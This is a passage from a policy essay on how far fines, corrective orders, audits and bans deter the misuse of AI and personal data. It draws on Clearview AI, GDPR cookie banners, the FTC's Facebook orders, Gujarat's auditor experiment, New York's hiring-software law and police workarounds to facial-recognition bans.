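| | Weeks 1–4 (no fine) | Weeks 5–16 (fine in six centres) | Weeks 17–20 (no fine) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled and did not fall when the fine ended. A common explanation is that the parents stopped feeling guilty once they could pay for the extra time. In Cooter's terms, they treated a sanction as a price. Gneezy and Rustichini put more weight on what the parents learned. The parents' contract did not say what would happen if they came late, so they might have worried that the centre would eventually exclude their child. The fine of 10 shekels suggested to them that nothing worse would happen, and they still believed this after the centre withdrew the fine.

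The result may not be very robust. In *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues described the same situation to people in an online survey and found that a fine reduced how often they expected to be late. They also did not find the change in moral attitudes that the popular explanation requires. The original experiment is stronger evidence about behaviour, because saying you would be punctual is easier than leaving work on time, but it covered only ten centres in one city.

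Companies differ from these parents in ways that should make fines work better. Guilt is less likely to restrain a company in the first place, so a fine has less guilt to remove. A company can also expect a larger penalty if it continues, whereas the parents paid the same 10 shekels every time. Gneezy and Rustichini thought it easy to imagine that a very large fine would have stopped the lateness.

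The learning explanation seems to apply to companies, and can also account for the paper mills. The mills had seen regulators ignore most violations, so they learned from a fine that the regulator was tougher than they had thought. The parents, who had feared something vague and possibly serious, learned that the centre was softer than they had expected. If this is right, a fine's effect depends on what firms expected before it.

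Firms that know a law only from its maximum fines may expect severe punishment. The AI Act allows fines of up to 7% of a company's turnover for prohibited practices, but companies can't yet know much about how authorities will use that power. If the first few fines are tiny, other companies may reasonably conclude that authorities are unlikely to impose anything near the maximum. *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025) quotes the environmental lawyer Michael Faure's warning that too low a fine can have a "perverse learning effect". Authorities should therefore choose early cases carefully, and might do better to start with one serious violation that justifies a large fine than with several minor ones.

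Some firms break the law because they do not understand it. *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* recommends giving these firms information and using deterrence mainly against deliberate offenders. The prospect of a fine may still give a careless company a reason to learn what the law says, but a larger fine would have little effect on one that has never heard of the rule.

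### Cookie banners in Europe

The GDPR offers more direct evidence about technology, because authorities have used it against both large technology companies and ordinary websites. GDPR fines had reached about €7.1 billion by January 2026, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026). That total shows how active the authorities have been, but not whether conduct improved.

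*A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance* (Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues, 2026) measured whether websites followed the rules on cookie consent. Websites need visitors' consent to track them with cookies, and refusing must be as easy as agreeing, so a banner with an "accept" button but no "reject" button breaks the rules. The study used archived copies of 11,364 websites in 30 European countries to reconstruct what visitors had seen at 25 points between 2018 and 2024. By its measure, compliance rose from 2.94% to 30.66%, and it was higher in countries where the regulator had issued more guidance and taken more action.

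Penalties also seem to have changed the behaviour of at least two large companies. In December 2021 the French data-protection authority, the CNIL, penalised Google and Meta because their cookie banners did not offer a "reject" option alongside "accept". Google then changed its banners throughout the EU, and Meta made similar changes outside France. The CNIL has authority only in France, so both companies did more than it could have forced them to. They may have expected other European regulators to do the same as the CNIL.

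It is much less clear how much of the general improvement is due to fines. Active regulators both explained and enforced the rules, and the study can't separate the effects of the two. Companies in countries with active regulators may also have been more willing to comply in the first place. One of the researchers works for the CNIL, which has an interest in the answer, although the method is open and automatic.

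The measurements are rough too. When the researchers checked 500 websites by hand, they found that their software had detected only 53% of the banners. Most of the archived pages came from computers in the United States, and a few websites show American visitors something different. These problems affect the exact percentages more than the trend, since missing half the banners would not by itself produce a tenfold increase.

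Many websites buy their consent banners from specialised suppliers. Dimova and colleagues found that most of the improvement in banners came from website owners, whom regulators hold responsible for consent, rather than from these suppliers. Among the five most popular suppliers, one included a reject button on 55% of pages and another on only 13%. The researchers want regulators to supervise the suppliers as well. The same problem could easily arise with AI if authorities fine the companies that use a system and ignore the company that designed it.

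Even after six years of enforcement, more than two-thirds of the banners failed the test. This is disappointing because fines should work better on cookie banners than on almost anything else in technology. Anyone with a browser can see whether a banner has a reject button, and adding one takes very little work, although the website may lose advertising income when visitors use it. Hidden violations that are expensive to fix should be harder to deter.

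Share prices can help show how large a penalty is, but they do not measure whether the company has stopped breaking the law. If a company's market value falls by more than the fine when an authority announces it, investors probably expect other losses, such as lawsuits or the end of a profitable practice. The total penalty is then larger than the fine, and F in the deterrence formula should be higher. If the shares rise, investors had probably feared something worse. Managers at other companies may also conclude that the penalty is milder than they had feared, as the parents in Haifa did.

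### How often authorities punish AI misuse

The deterrence formula also depends on p, the chance that an authority detects and fines a violation. The nearest thing to an estimate for AI comes from *What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025), which examined 1,060 incidents in a public database of harm and controversy involving AI and found punitive consequences in 114 of them, or 10.75%. Regulators and other government bodies imposed those consequences in 101 cases.

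This figure does not confirm the one-in-ten chance in the worked examples above, because it is not a detection rate, and correcting it could raise or lower it.

The database relies mainly on news reports and other public sources, so it leaves out violations that nobody noticed. Suppose only one in five unlawful uses of AI becomes public, and authorities punish 10.75% of those. The chance of punishment is then about 2%. To deter a violation worth €10 million, a fine would have to exceed €465 million instead of €93 million.

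However, many of the incidents may have been legal. A company can embarrass itself with an offensive chatbot without breaking any law, and no authority should punish it for that. If half the incidents were legal and all the punishments were for the other half, authorities punished 21.5% of the known violations. If there were also no hidden violations, a fine of about €47 million would be enough. Some of the more recent cases may have led to penalties after the researchers collected their data.

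The 114 cases also include outcomes other than fines on companies, such as Rite Aid's ban, the arrest of a man who used AI to make fake nude images of someone he was stalking, and the dismissal of a German magazine editor who had published a fake interview written by AI. A company estimating its chance of being fined would have to exclude these.

Finally, the researchers used a language model to classify most of the incidents, and it agreed with human coders 87% of the time on what had happened. That is good enough to support one of the main findings, that companies issue statements much more often than they pay compensation. It is less reliable for a category that covers only about a tenth of the incidents, because a modest number of mistakes could change its total considerably.

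The study is more useful for showing at what stage cases end. Regulators and other government bodies investigated 220 of the incidents, about one in five. If all 101 of their punishments followed these investigations, they punished someone in nearly half of the cases they investigated. Companies under investigation would then face a much higher chance of punishment, and hiring more investigators might deter misuse more than raising fines. However, regulators probably choose the strongest cases first, so additional investigations would lead to punishment less often.

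Figures for data protection have a similar weakness. *Weak Enforcement and Low Compliance in PCI DSS* (2025) calculates the number of GDPR penalties per 10,000 organisations, but warns that the true rate is lower because the GDPR also covers organisations outside the EU. The rate also does not show how many organisations broke the law, so a low rate could reflect compliance rather than weak enforcement.

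Regulators issued roughly one fine for every 18 violations by the paper mills, or about 6%. That rate is lower than the one for AI incidents, but the mills still responded strongly. The difference is that the mills reported the violations themselves. A mill that exceeded its limit knew that the regulator would find out and could fine it, whereas a company that misuses AI can often hope that the regulator will never know.

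A company's estimate of its chance of getting caught may also differ from any rate researchers could calculate. *How to Punish a Corporation* notes that potential offenders largely underestimate this chance, but cautions that the finding comes from research on individual crime and may not apply to companies. A company with a legal department should be able to make a better estimate than an individual offender, but the product team that decides to launch an AI system may never ask the lawyers.

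### Why AI misuse is harder to deter

An inspector who suspects a paper mill of polluting can sample its wastewater and compare the result with the permit. To find out whether hiring software discriminates, an investigator needs records of who applied and whom the software rejected, and then has to decide whether any difference between groups has a lawful explanation. The company may not have kept those records, or it may have changed the software since, so the investigator can no longer test the version that caused the harm.

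The mills received about 1.1 inspections a year each, mainly to check that their reports were accurate. Few companies that use AI can expect to be inspected that often. Rare inspections can still deter violations, since OSHA and its state counterparts visited fewer than 1% of workplaces a year and firms still reacted to news about their neighbours. But workers at those firms saw the dangers every day and could complain to OSHA, whereas an employee who uses AI software may not know how it treats people.

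Penalties for AI misuse also arrive late. The FTC announced its case against Rite Aid more than three years after the company stopped using facial recognition, and about eleven years after it started. At an interest rate of 10%, a fine of €100 million costs a firm about €96 million in today's money if it will pay in five months, but only €68 million if it will pay in four years. A start-up that may not exist in four years will discount the fine even more.

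Long gaps between cases may weaken deterrence more than the interest does. In the second year after a fine, the estimated reduction in violations at paper mills was only 27% and no longer statistically significant. Mills seem to have judged the regulator mainly by what it had done recently. If AI companies do the same, an authority that brings one large case every few years will deter less than one that fines somebody every year, even if the fines add up to the same amount.

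This suggests that fines should deter some kinds of AI misuse much better than others. A company that sells a nudifier has to advertise it, so officials can find and test it, much as anyone can check a cookie banner. A landlord who uses software that quietly marks down applicants of one race is less likely to be caught. For hidden violations like this, making companies report what their systems do is probably more useful than raising the maximum fine.

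The mills show that such a duty would need a measurable limit, frequent reports and criminal penalties for lying. New York City's law on hiring software requires yearly reports but sets no limit.

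## Are fines paid, orders obeyed and audits reliable?

In the deterrence formula, a fine counts as paid as soon as an authority imposes it. The case for corrective orders depends on firms obeying them, or at least on an outside assessor noticing if they don't. Clearview AI, the American facial-recognition company, is a good test of whether firms pay fines and obey orders, because authorities and courts on both sides of the Atlantic have tried almost every remedy on it except an audit.

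### Clearview AI

Clearview copies photographs from public websites and uses AI to convert each face into measurements that a computer can search. A customer who uploads a picture of a stranger gets any photographs of that person in the database, with links to the pages where they appeared. The company claims to have collected more than 60 billion photographs, according to noyb, an Austrian privacy group.

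Four European data-protection authorities have fined Clearview a total of €95.7 million. Italy, Greece and France each imposed €20 million in 2022. France added €5.2 million in 2023 because Clearview had not obeyed the order that came with its fine, and the Dutch authority imposed €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview had not paid any of it by April 2025, according to Solomon's *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (2025), a joint investigation by Greek and Italian journalists. Six months later, noyb reported that the company was still ignoring the fines.

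The authorities can't collect because Clearview appears to have no offices, assets or representatives in the EU, and no treaty makes American courts enforce a Greek or Italian fine. Greece sent its decision through its foreign ministry to its consulate in New York, which recorded in September 2024 that no Clearview representative had come to receive it. Italy also went through its consulate and got no reply, and its state lawyers advised hiring an American law firm.

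Greek officials never expected the €20 million fine to be paid. According to Solomon, they considered a reprimand but chose the fine for its symbolic weight, and one official called this a strategy of "name and shame". Publicity can deter other firms, as OSHA's press releases did. Greek companies, whose bank accounts the tax authority can reach, will probably conclude from an unpaid fine that the regulator is willing to be severe, but foreign companies with no assets in Europe will probably conclude that they can ignore the regulator.

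The European authorities also ordered Clearview to stop collecting Europeans' photographs and to delete the ones it had. It appears to have ignored these orders too. Enforcing a deletion order depends on the company's cooperation even more than collecting a fine does, because an authority can sometimes seize money without the company's help but can't delete files from servers in another country.

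Clearview says it cannot obey an order to delete French residents' data because, as its former chief executive Hoan Ton-That argued, nobody can tell from a photograph whether a person is French. That is a reasonable objection to deleting a whole country's data at once, although the difficulty results partly from how Clearview chose to build its database. The objection doesn't apply to individuals who come forward. Clearview told the Hamburg data-protection authority that it had deleted certain data, and it runs an opt-out programme in Illinois.

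### Clearview's British appeal

Britain is the only European country where Clearview has contested a penalty in court. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data-protection regulator, fined it £7.5 million in May 2022 and ordered it to delete British residents' data. In 2023 the First-tier Tribunal, which hears appeals against the regulator, ruled that the ICO had no jurisdiction. The Upper Tribunal reversed that decision in October 2025, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025), and then allowed Clearview to appeal.

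The Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026 and does not appear to have given judgment yet. British law covers a foreign company if its use of data relates to monitoring the behaviour of people in Britain. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the judges must decide whether Clearview itself monitors people, whether its work is closely enough related to its customers' monitoring, and whether it escapes the law because those customers are foreign governments. The article takes its account of Clearview's arguments from Privacy International, a charity that supports the ICO in the case.

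Clearview seems to have more to fear from the deletion order than from the fine. *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026) reports the company's argument that deleting the data could end its business. The fine, about $10 million, is less than 5% of what the company was worth in early 2024. A victory for the ICO would not end the case, because the Upper Tribunal sent the question of whether Clearview broke the law back to the First-tier Tribunal, which has not yet decided it. If the ICO wins there too, it will face the same problem of collecting from an American company.

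### What worked in the United States

The most effective measure against Clearview was probably a conduct ban it accepted in Illinois. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had sued it under the state's Biometric Information Privacy Act, which restricts what companies may do with people's face data. The May 2022 settlement permanently bars Clearview from giving private parties access to its database unless it complies with the Illinois law, and requires the opt-out programme for Illinois residents.

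Since the settlement "at the latest", Clearview's customers have included only government agencies and their contractors, according to *In re: Clearview AI* (2026), a ruling in a related case by the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. Clearview had told an Illinois court in May 2020 that it was closing the accounts of private customers. So, as with Rite Aid, the ban partly confirmed something the company had already done. But it did more than the Rite Aid order, because Clearview is still in business and would presumably like to have private customers again.

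Clearview probably gave up those customers because of the lawsuits. The Illinois law lets people claim $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. Illinois has more than 12 million residents, and claims of $1,000 from 225,000 of them would have equalled the company's estimated value. Unlike the Greek authority, an Illinois court can also enforce its decisions against a company based in New York.

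Clearview also had much less reason to defy the ban than the European orders, because the ban did fairly little damage to its business. It kept its database and its government customers, who are its main market. The European orders would have required it to delete a large part of the database, perhaps all of it if Clearview is right that it can't sort faces by country.

Clearview has also followed newer American laws without being sued first. The Seventh Circuit notes that when states passed new laws on biometric data, Clearview either extended its opt-out programme to those states or stopped doing business there. It therefore probably defies European authorities because it thinks they cannot hurt it.

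### Paying victims with shares

Clearview was also too poor to pay a large penalty in the United States. People whose faces were in its database sued it for money, and the courts combined their cases into one class action. The first settlement talks failed because Clearview could not afford a large immediate payment. According to the Seventh Circuit, the retired judge who mediated said Clearview could not have paid even a judgment of some tens of millions of dollars. On that evidence, it could not have paid the European fines in full even if American courts had been willing to enforce them.

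The parties then agreed that Clearview's victims would receive the value of a 23% stake in the company if it went public or was sold. The stake was worth about $51.75 million at Clearview's estimated valuation of $225 million in January 2024. A court-appointed settlement master could instead sell the stake or, by 30 September 2027, demand 17% of Clearview's revenue since the court's final approval.

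The cash alternative could be worth much less than the stake. Clearview's accounts are confidential, but if its revenue were $20 million a year, 17% of it over the two and a half years from March 2025 would be $8.5 million. The appeals judges criticised the lower court for approving the deal without examining Clearview's revenue.

Young AI companies may have a high valuation but little cash to pay a fine. Giving victims a stake in the company solves this problem, and it costs the founders more if the company does well. But the victims then profit from the practice they sued over. Two of them objected that the deal tied their compensation to the expansion of the invasion of privacy that the case was meant to stop. None of the eight people who originally represented the class accepted the settlement, and the lead lawyers replaced them all.

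The Seventh Circuit annulled the approval of the settlement on 13 July 2026 because nobody had negotiated on behalf of the victims who would receive the least. Illinois residents would get ten shares each, residents of California, New York and Virginia five, and everyone else one. The court found no inherent problem with paying victims in shares, or with a deal that put no new limits on Clearview's business. The case is back in the lower court, so this measure hasn't yet cost Clearview any money either, although its lawyer said the company had begun to set some aside.

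### Going after managers and customers

If an authority can't enforce the law against a company, it may be able to act against people connected with it. In October 2025, noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers. European data-protection law lets member states add criminal penalties, and Austria has done so for some violations. The managers could face prison, particularly if they travel to Europe. TRT World's *Austria becomes latest battleground against Clearview AI* (2025) describes the case as a test of whether criminal law can succeed where fines have had limited success. The case depends on Austrian prosecutors taking it up, and there is no public sign yet that they have brought charges.

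The Dutch authority has looked into whether Clearview's directors are personally liable. It has also warned Dutch organisations that they could face significant penalties for using Clearview. Penalising customers seems more promising, because they have addresses and bank accounts in the country. Sweden's data-protection authority had already done this in 2021, when it fined the national police for using Clearview.

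Clearview says it has no customers in the EU. If this is true, the European authorities may have achieved more than the unpaid fines suggest, because the threat of action against customers could have helped keep the company out of the market. But Clearview doesn't need European customers to collect photos of Europeans' faces, and police elsewhere can still search for them.

| Measure against Clearview | Effect so far | State in December 2026 |
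|---|---|---|
| Fines in four EU countries (€95.7 million) | No known payment | Unchallenged and apparently uncollected |
| EU bans and deletion orders | Apparently ignored | In force on paper |
| UK fine and deletion order | None known | Court of Appeal has heard the case |
| Illinois settlement with the ACLU | No sales to private companies | In force permanently |
| Settlement paid in shares | None of the money has reached victims | Annulled and back in the lower court |
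| Austrian criminal complaint | None known | No charges announced |

### Fines that courts annul

Clearview is an extreme case. The largest technology companies have offices and a lot of money in Europe, so authorities should eventually be able to collect from them. But collection can take years, and courts overturn some of the fines.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises many of these companies because their European headquarters are in Ireland. It has imposed about €4.5 billion in fines, but companies have paid barely €20 million, less than half of one percent, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). A court has to confirm an Irish fine before it becomes payable, and a company can delay this for years by appealing. Companies may still have to pay the rest, since many of the cases are open, but the headline totals for data-protection fines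 are a poor measure of what companies have paid so far.

The deterrence formula can take account of this. Let q be the share of an announced fine that a company expects to pay in the end. The threat then deters the company only if

p × q × F > G

In the earlier example, a company gained €10 million and had a one-in-ten chance of punishment, so the fine had to exceed €100 million. If companies expect to pay only half of what authorities announce, the fine has to exceed €200 million. Clearview has so far paid none of its fines in Europe, and at that rate no fine would be large enough to deter it.

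In 2021, Luxembourg's data-protection authority, the CNPD, fined Amazon a then-record €746 million over its use of people's data for targeted adverts. The country's Administrative Court annulled the fine on 12 March 2026. The court confirmed most of the violations it examined, but found that the CNPD had skipped two analyses that EU case law now requires before a fine (PPC Land, *Luxembourg court annuls Amazon's €746M GDPR fine, sends case back to regulator*, 2026). The CNPD has to do those analyses and can then fine Amazon again.

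The CNPD had also ordered Amazon to bring its advertising practices into line with the law, and it says in its statement on the ruling that Amazon did so (CNPD, 2026). The regulator has an interest in reporting success, but if it is right, the corrective order changed Amazon's conduct while the fine was still in dispute. At the paper mills, by contrast, orders without a payment had no detectable effect. Amazon faced an enormous fine at the same time, so it may have obeyed the order partly to avoid making things worse.

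Italy's case against OpenAI went even worse for the regulator. In November 2024, the Italian data-protection authority, the Garante, fined the company €15 million and ordered it to run a public information campaign. The regulator alleged, among other things, that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without a proper legal basis and had failed to report a data breach in March 2023. A Rome court suspended the decision in March 2025, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), and annulled it on 18 March 2026. The annulment cancelled both the fine and the campaign, according to *OpenAI Prevails in Landmark Italian AI and GDPR Enforcement Case* (2026) by WSGR, OpenAI's law firm.

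According to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*, the court decided the case on a single point of jurisdiction. It never considered whether OpenAI had broken the law. Under EU rules, the authority in the country of a company's main European establishment leads cross-border cases. *OpenAI's €15M ChatGPT fine, annulled in 2026* explains that Ireland had become the lead authority for OpenAI. The company had no main European establishment when the Garante began investigating in 2023, but it opened one in Ireland before the Garante reached its decision.

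OpenAI may have chosen Ireland for ordinary business reasons, as many American companies have. But if a company can change its regulator during an investigation, the first regulator's work may be wasted. Lawmakers could prevent this by letting the authority that opens a case finish it.

Very large fines also give companies more reason to fight them in court. Even if Amazon had seen only a one-in-ten chance of getting its €746 million fine annulled, spending up to about €75 million on lawyers would have made sense. With a €1 million fine, the same chance would justify spending only €100,000. An authority that wants to set an example quickly may therefore do better with a moderate fine and a very careful decision than with a record fine that a court annuls five years later.

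### Facebook's privacy assessors

The FTC's orders against Facebook are the best long-running test of mandated audits at a large technology company. In 2011 the agency accused Facebook of telling users they could keep their information private and then repeatedly allowing it to become public. The final order, from August 2012, required Facebook to have an outside assessor examine its privacy programme every two years for 20 years.

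The accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), which did the early assessments, concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively in the two years to February 2017. During that period, in December 2015, The Guardian reported that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica was using data taken from millions of Facebook users. Facebook asked the people involved to confirm that they had deleted the data, and they said they had. In March 2018, newspapers reported that at least some of it still existed. The data had come from as many as 87 million people.

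Journalists and a whistleblower, not the assessor PwC, exposed the problem. PwC understandably missed the transfer itself in that assessment, since most of the data had left Facebook before February 2015. It is harder to explain why PwC found the controls satisfactory at a company that had accepted a promise of deletion without checking it.

How reliable the reviews were depended partly on what the FTC had asked for. In *Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders*, the lawyer Megan Gray (2018) points out that the orders required assessments, which are less demanding than audits. An assessor could rely heavily on what the company's managers said and test the company against its own controls. The assessor could therefore conclude that Facebook's existing controls worked even if Facebook had no good way to check what outside developers did with data.

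The 2012 order also probably gave the FTC its only way to get a civil penalty for most of Facebook's later misconduct. In 2019 the FTC accused Facebook of violating the order, for example by misleading users about how much of their data their friends' apps could collect. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion.

The new order, which a court approved in 2020, has much stricter rules for the assessor. The FTC must approve the assessor, who may not rely mainly on management's assertions. The chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, must regularly certify that the company is complying, and can face personal penalties for a false certification.

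In May 2023 the FTC said the new assessor had found several gaps and weaknesses in the privacy programme, and that the company, by then called Meta, had violated the order again. The FTC proposed to ban Meta from making money from data about users under 18 and to stop it launching new products until the assessor confirmed that the privacy programme met the requirements. Meta called this a political stunt and challenged it in court.

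Assessors found more problems after the FTC tightened the rules. The tighter rules may not be the reason, because the second assessor examined a different programme and everyone involved was more alert after Cambridge Analytica. The findings also don't show that audits make a company obey. The FTC accused Meta of violating both orders, and Meta had already paid a record fine before the second accusation.

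### An experiment on auditors in Gujarat

In Facebook's case, we can't separate the effect of the auditing rules from that of everything else that changed. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) used a randomized experiment to isolate the effect of auditing rules in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They worked with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories with high pollution potential have to undergo a yearly audit. Normally, each factory chose and paid its auditor, so an auditor who reported bad results might not be hired again.

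The experiment covered 473 factories and lasted two years. About half of them carried on as usual. For the other half, the researchers changed the system in several ways:

- They assigned auditors to factories at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
- Independent engineers repeated some of the auditors' measurements, often at the same chimney, to check them.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their reports were accurate.

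Under the normal system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates, a kind of air pollution, but the independent measurements put the figure at 59%. If the 7% were all genuine violators, the auditors missed or concealed almost nine in ten violators. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, which is hard to explain by honest mistakes.

Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. Auditing firms that worked under both systems at once were more honest under the new one, which suggests that the system mattered more than the auditors' competence or character. The factories' emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average, a moderate improvement that came mostly from the worst polluters.

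The researchers introduced most of the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Random assignment without any checks might have achieved much less. The results from Gujarat's factories also may not apply to AI companies. A chimney reading is a single number with a legal limit, while an auditor of hiring software has to decide which groups to compare and which data to use, and can make those choices to please a client without falsifying anything.

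Audits of AI systems should be easier to repeat than audits of pollution. A factory's emissions change from day to day, so two accurate measurements can differ. If a company keeps the test data and the version of the system that the auditor tested, a second auditor can run the same test and should get nearly the same result. An authority that required companies to keep both could repeat a random 10% of audits at modest cost.

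Few AI audits have the safeguards used in Gujarat. In its settlement over housing advertisements, Meta proposed its own reviewer, although the Justice Department had to agree. The EU's Digital Services Act forbids fees that depend on the result, but it lets a platform pick its auditor, who may hope to be hired again next year. A regulator could instead assign auditors itself and pay them from a levy on all the companies in an industry. This would cost companies about the same as hiring auditors directly.

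### New York City's audits of hiring software

In July 2023 New York City began enforcing Local Law 144, which requires employers to publish summaries of yearly bias audits of their hiring software. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers, much as a job applicant would. They found audit reports from only 18 employers, fewer than 5%, and the required notices to applicants from 13.

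The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such software. The law covers a tool only if it replaces or substantially assists human decisions, and the city's rules define this narrowly. An employer doesn't need an audit if it decides that its recruiters still have the main say, and nobody outside the company can tell whether they do. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because a missing report could mean that an employer is exempt or that it is ignoring the law.

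An employer whose audit gives a bad result has a further reason not to publish it. A published gap between racial groups could help rejected applicants sue under discrimination law, where damages can be far larger than the city's penalties. The city can fine an employer up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of use without an audit counts as a separate violation, so a year's fines could still exceed $500,000, although the employer pays only if the city detects the violations.

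New York City has mostly waited for complaints. The State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025 and found that the responsible department had received only two complaints about hiring software in two years. One reason is that applicants rarely know that software rejected them. Complaining was also difficult, as 75% of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made to the city's helpline did not reach the right department.

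The Comptroller also checked the department's review of 32 companies, which had found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. Some of these might be lawful on closer inspection, but the difference is still very large. It resembles the gap between the two sets of measurements in Gujarat, except that the department had no client to please. Its reviewers may have lacked the expertise or the time.

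The audits that do take place also have problems. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) is based on interviews with 16 people who worked with the law, including auditors. They said the law's definitions were unclear, even of who counts as an independent auditor, and that the data they needed was hard to get. Employers often buy their software from a vendor, which may hold the relevant data and has little reason to share it.

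The obvious fix would be to require every large employer to file a statement saying whether it uses hiring software and why it thinks the law does or doesn't apply. A false statement would then itself be a violation, as it was for the paper mills. The city could check a random sample each year instead of waiting for applicants to complain about something they can't see.

### Inspections for prohibited practices

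An authority can also inspect firms itself. Denmark's Agency for Digital Government (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen), which enforces parts of the AI Act, announced in September 2026 that it had completed its first inspections for prohibited AI practices (*Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet*, 2026). Telemarketing was one of the industries it inspected.

Call centres are a sensible place to look for breaches of Article 5 of the AI Act, which forbids employers to use AI to infer their workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Some call-centre software analyses the tone of people's voices. An inspector mainly has to find out whether the software infers workers' emotions and whether the company uses that function. This is much easier than deciding whether a hiring tool is fair, and it doesn't rely on an auditor who depends on the company for future work.

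Such an inspection can still miss a function that the company switched off before the inspector arrived, so the inspector should also ask for contracts, invoices and records of past use. Like the paper mills, companies will take notice only if they think an inspector might visit them too.

Inspections could also show roughly how many violators normally escape, a figure that every estimate of deterrence for AI lacks. If the agency inspected some companies at random, it could estimate how common violations are from the share it found breaking the law, and so how many normally go undetected.

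## Can a ban be evaded through vendors?

A ban on a technology achieves little if the firm can still get the results. A shop chain that may not run facial recognition loses almost nothing if a security contractor runs it instead and phones the manager whenever a suspected shoplifter walks in. A ban can lose its effect in at least five ways:

- A contractor does the forbidden work on the firm's behalf.
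- An organisation outside the ban runs the system for its own reasons and shares the results.
- The product comes back under another name, or a slightly different product does the same job.
- The business or its data passes to a new owner that the ban does not bind.
- People in a country that has blocked a service reach it through a connection abroad.

Hiring a contractor is the most obvious way to evade a ban, because many firms never ran the technology themselves. In its complaint against Rite Aid, the FTC (2023) said that two vendors had operated and supported the facial recognition system on the company's behalf and at its direction. If the later order had only forbidden Rite Aid to operate such a system, the company could have hired another vendor and claimed to comply.

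Few firms have been under a conduct ban on AI, so there is little evidence of how often they would try to evade one through vendors. The best-documented evasions involve American police.

### Police who asked their neighbours

By May 2024, 21 American cities or counties and the state of Vermont had voted to stop their police from using facial recognition, as MacMillan (2024) reported in The Washington Post. These bans apply to public bodies, not firms, and a city's ban does not normally cover the police in the next town.

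Some of the bans openly allow officers to get facial recognition results from elsewhere. The Markup's *Police Say They Can Use Facial Recognition, Despite Bans* (2021) examined 17 bans, and in six of the cities officials said police could still use outside sources. Pittsburgh's ban exempts technology operated by other government bodies. A councillor who voted for it under protest told his colleagues it would not stop facial recognition. In Madison, Wisconsin, a police spokesman said officers could use results from businesses. The police chief of Northampton, Massachusetts, thought her department could use results from businesses and other agencies. An ACLU lawyer replied that the city's law forbids spending any resources, including staff time, on facial recognition and has no exceptions.

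Austin, Texas, tried to prevent this with a 2020 resolution that covers "information obtained" from facial recognition as well as the technology itself. Austin officers still received the results of at least 13 searches from the police in Leander, a suburb about 30 miles away that had access to Clearview AI. MacMillan found at least six emails in which Austin officers explicitly asked for a search. In at least seven other cases, Leander sent results, but it wasn't clear whether anyone had asked for them. One Austin detective wrote that the robbery unit had referred him to the Leander officer who ran most of the searches. The Austin department said it had never authorised any of this.

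San Francisco's police asked outside agencies for at least five searches after the city's ban took effect in 2019. None produced a match. A police spokesman acknowledged that the requests had violated the ban, but the department faced no consequences from the city.

Austin's ban was worded about as well as a lawyer could manage, but it failed because officers could easily get help and had little reason to expect that anyone would find out. Clearview's rules did not stop them either. The company forbids customers to share their access with other agencies, and in 2023 it said it would restrict the export of results, but the Leander officer seems to have copied the pictures into emails.

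### The private cameras of New Orleans

In New Orleans, the outside organisation was a private non-profit. A 2022 ordinance let the police use facial recognition only to look for specific suspects in violent crimes. Officers had to send a still image to a state facility, where at least two trained examiners had to agree on a match. The department also had to report its searches to the city council.

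Meanwhile, Project NOLA, a group run by former police officer Bryan Lagarde, was building a network of cameras on private property. From early 2023, more than 200 of them could recognise faces. When a camera spotted someone on the group's watch list, an app sent the person's name and location to officers' phones. The Washington Post's *Police secretly monitored New Orleans with facial recognition cameras* (2025) revealed the arrangement. The cameras had played a role in dozens of arrests, including those of at least four people charged only with nonviolent crimes. None of these cases appeared in the department's reports to the council.

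Officers preferred the private system, probably because it appeared to lead to more arrests. The official procedure had helped with one arrest since October 2022, while Project NOLA claimed at least 34 since early 2023. Nobody outside the group can verify that figure.

People still disagree about whether the police broke the law. The city had no contract with Project NOLA and did not own the cameras. Jason Williams, the district attorney, compared a call from Lagarde to a call from a neighbour who sees a crime through her window. EPIC's *Project Dystopia* calls the police's use of the system a clear violation of the ordinance. The Marshall Project's *How AI-Powered Police Forces Watch Your Every Move* (2025) says the underlying problem is that the city wrote its rules on the assumption that the police would do the searching.

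Williams's comparison is less convincing because information flowed both ways between the police and Project NOLA. The Washington Post describes a detective investigating a stolen phone who sent Lagarde pictures of the thief. Project NOLA used them to find a clearer image and a possible name. After the police obtained a warrant, Lagarde put the man on the watch list, and the cameras detected him a few days later. The police wrote in their report that Lagarde had helped identify the suspect, but did not mention facial recognition.

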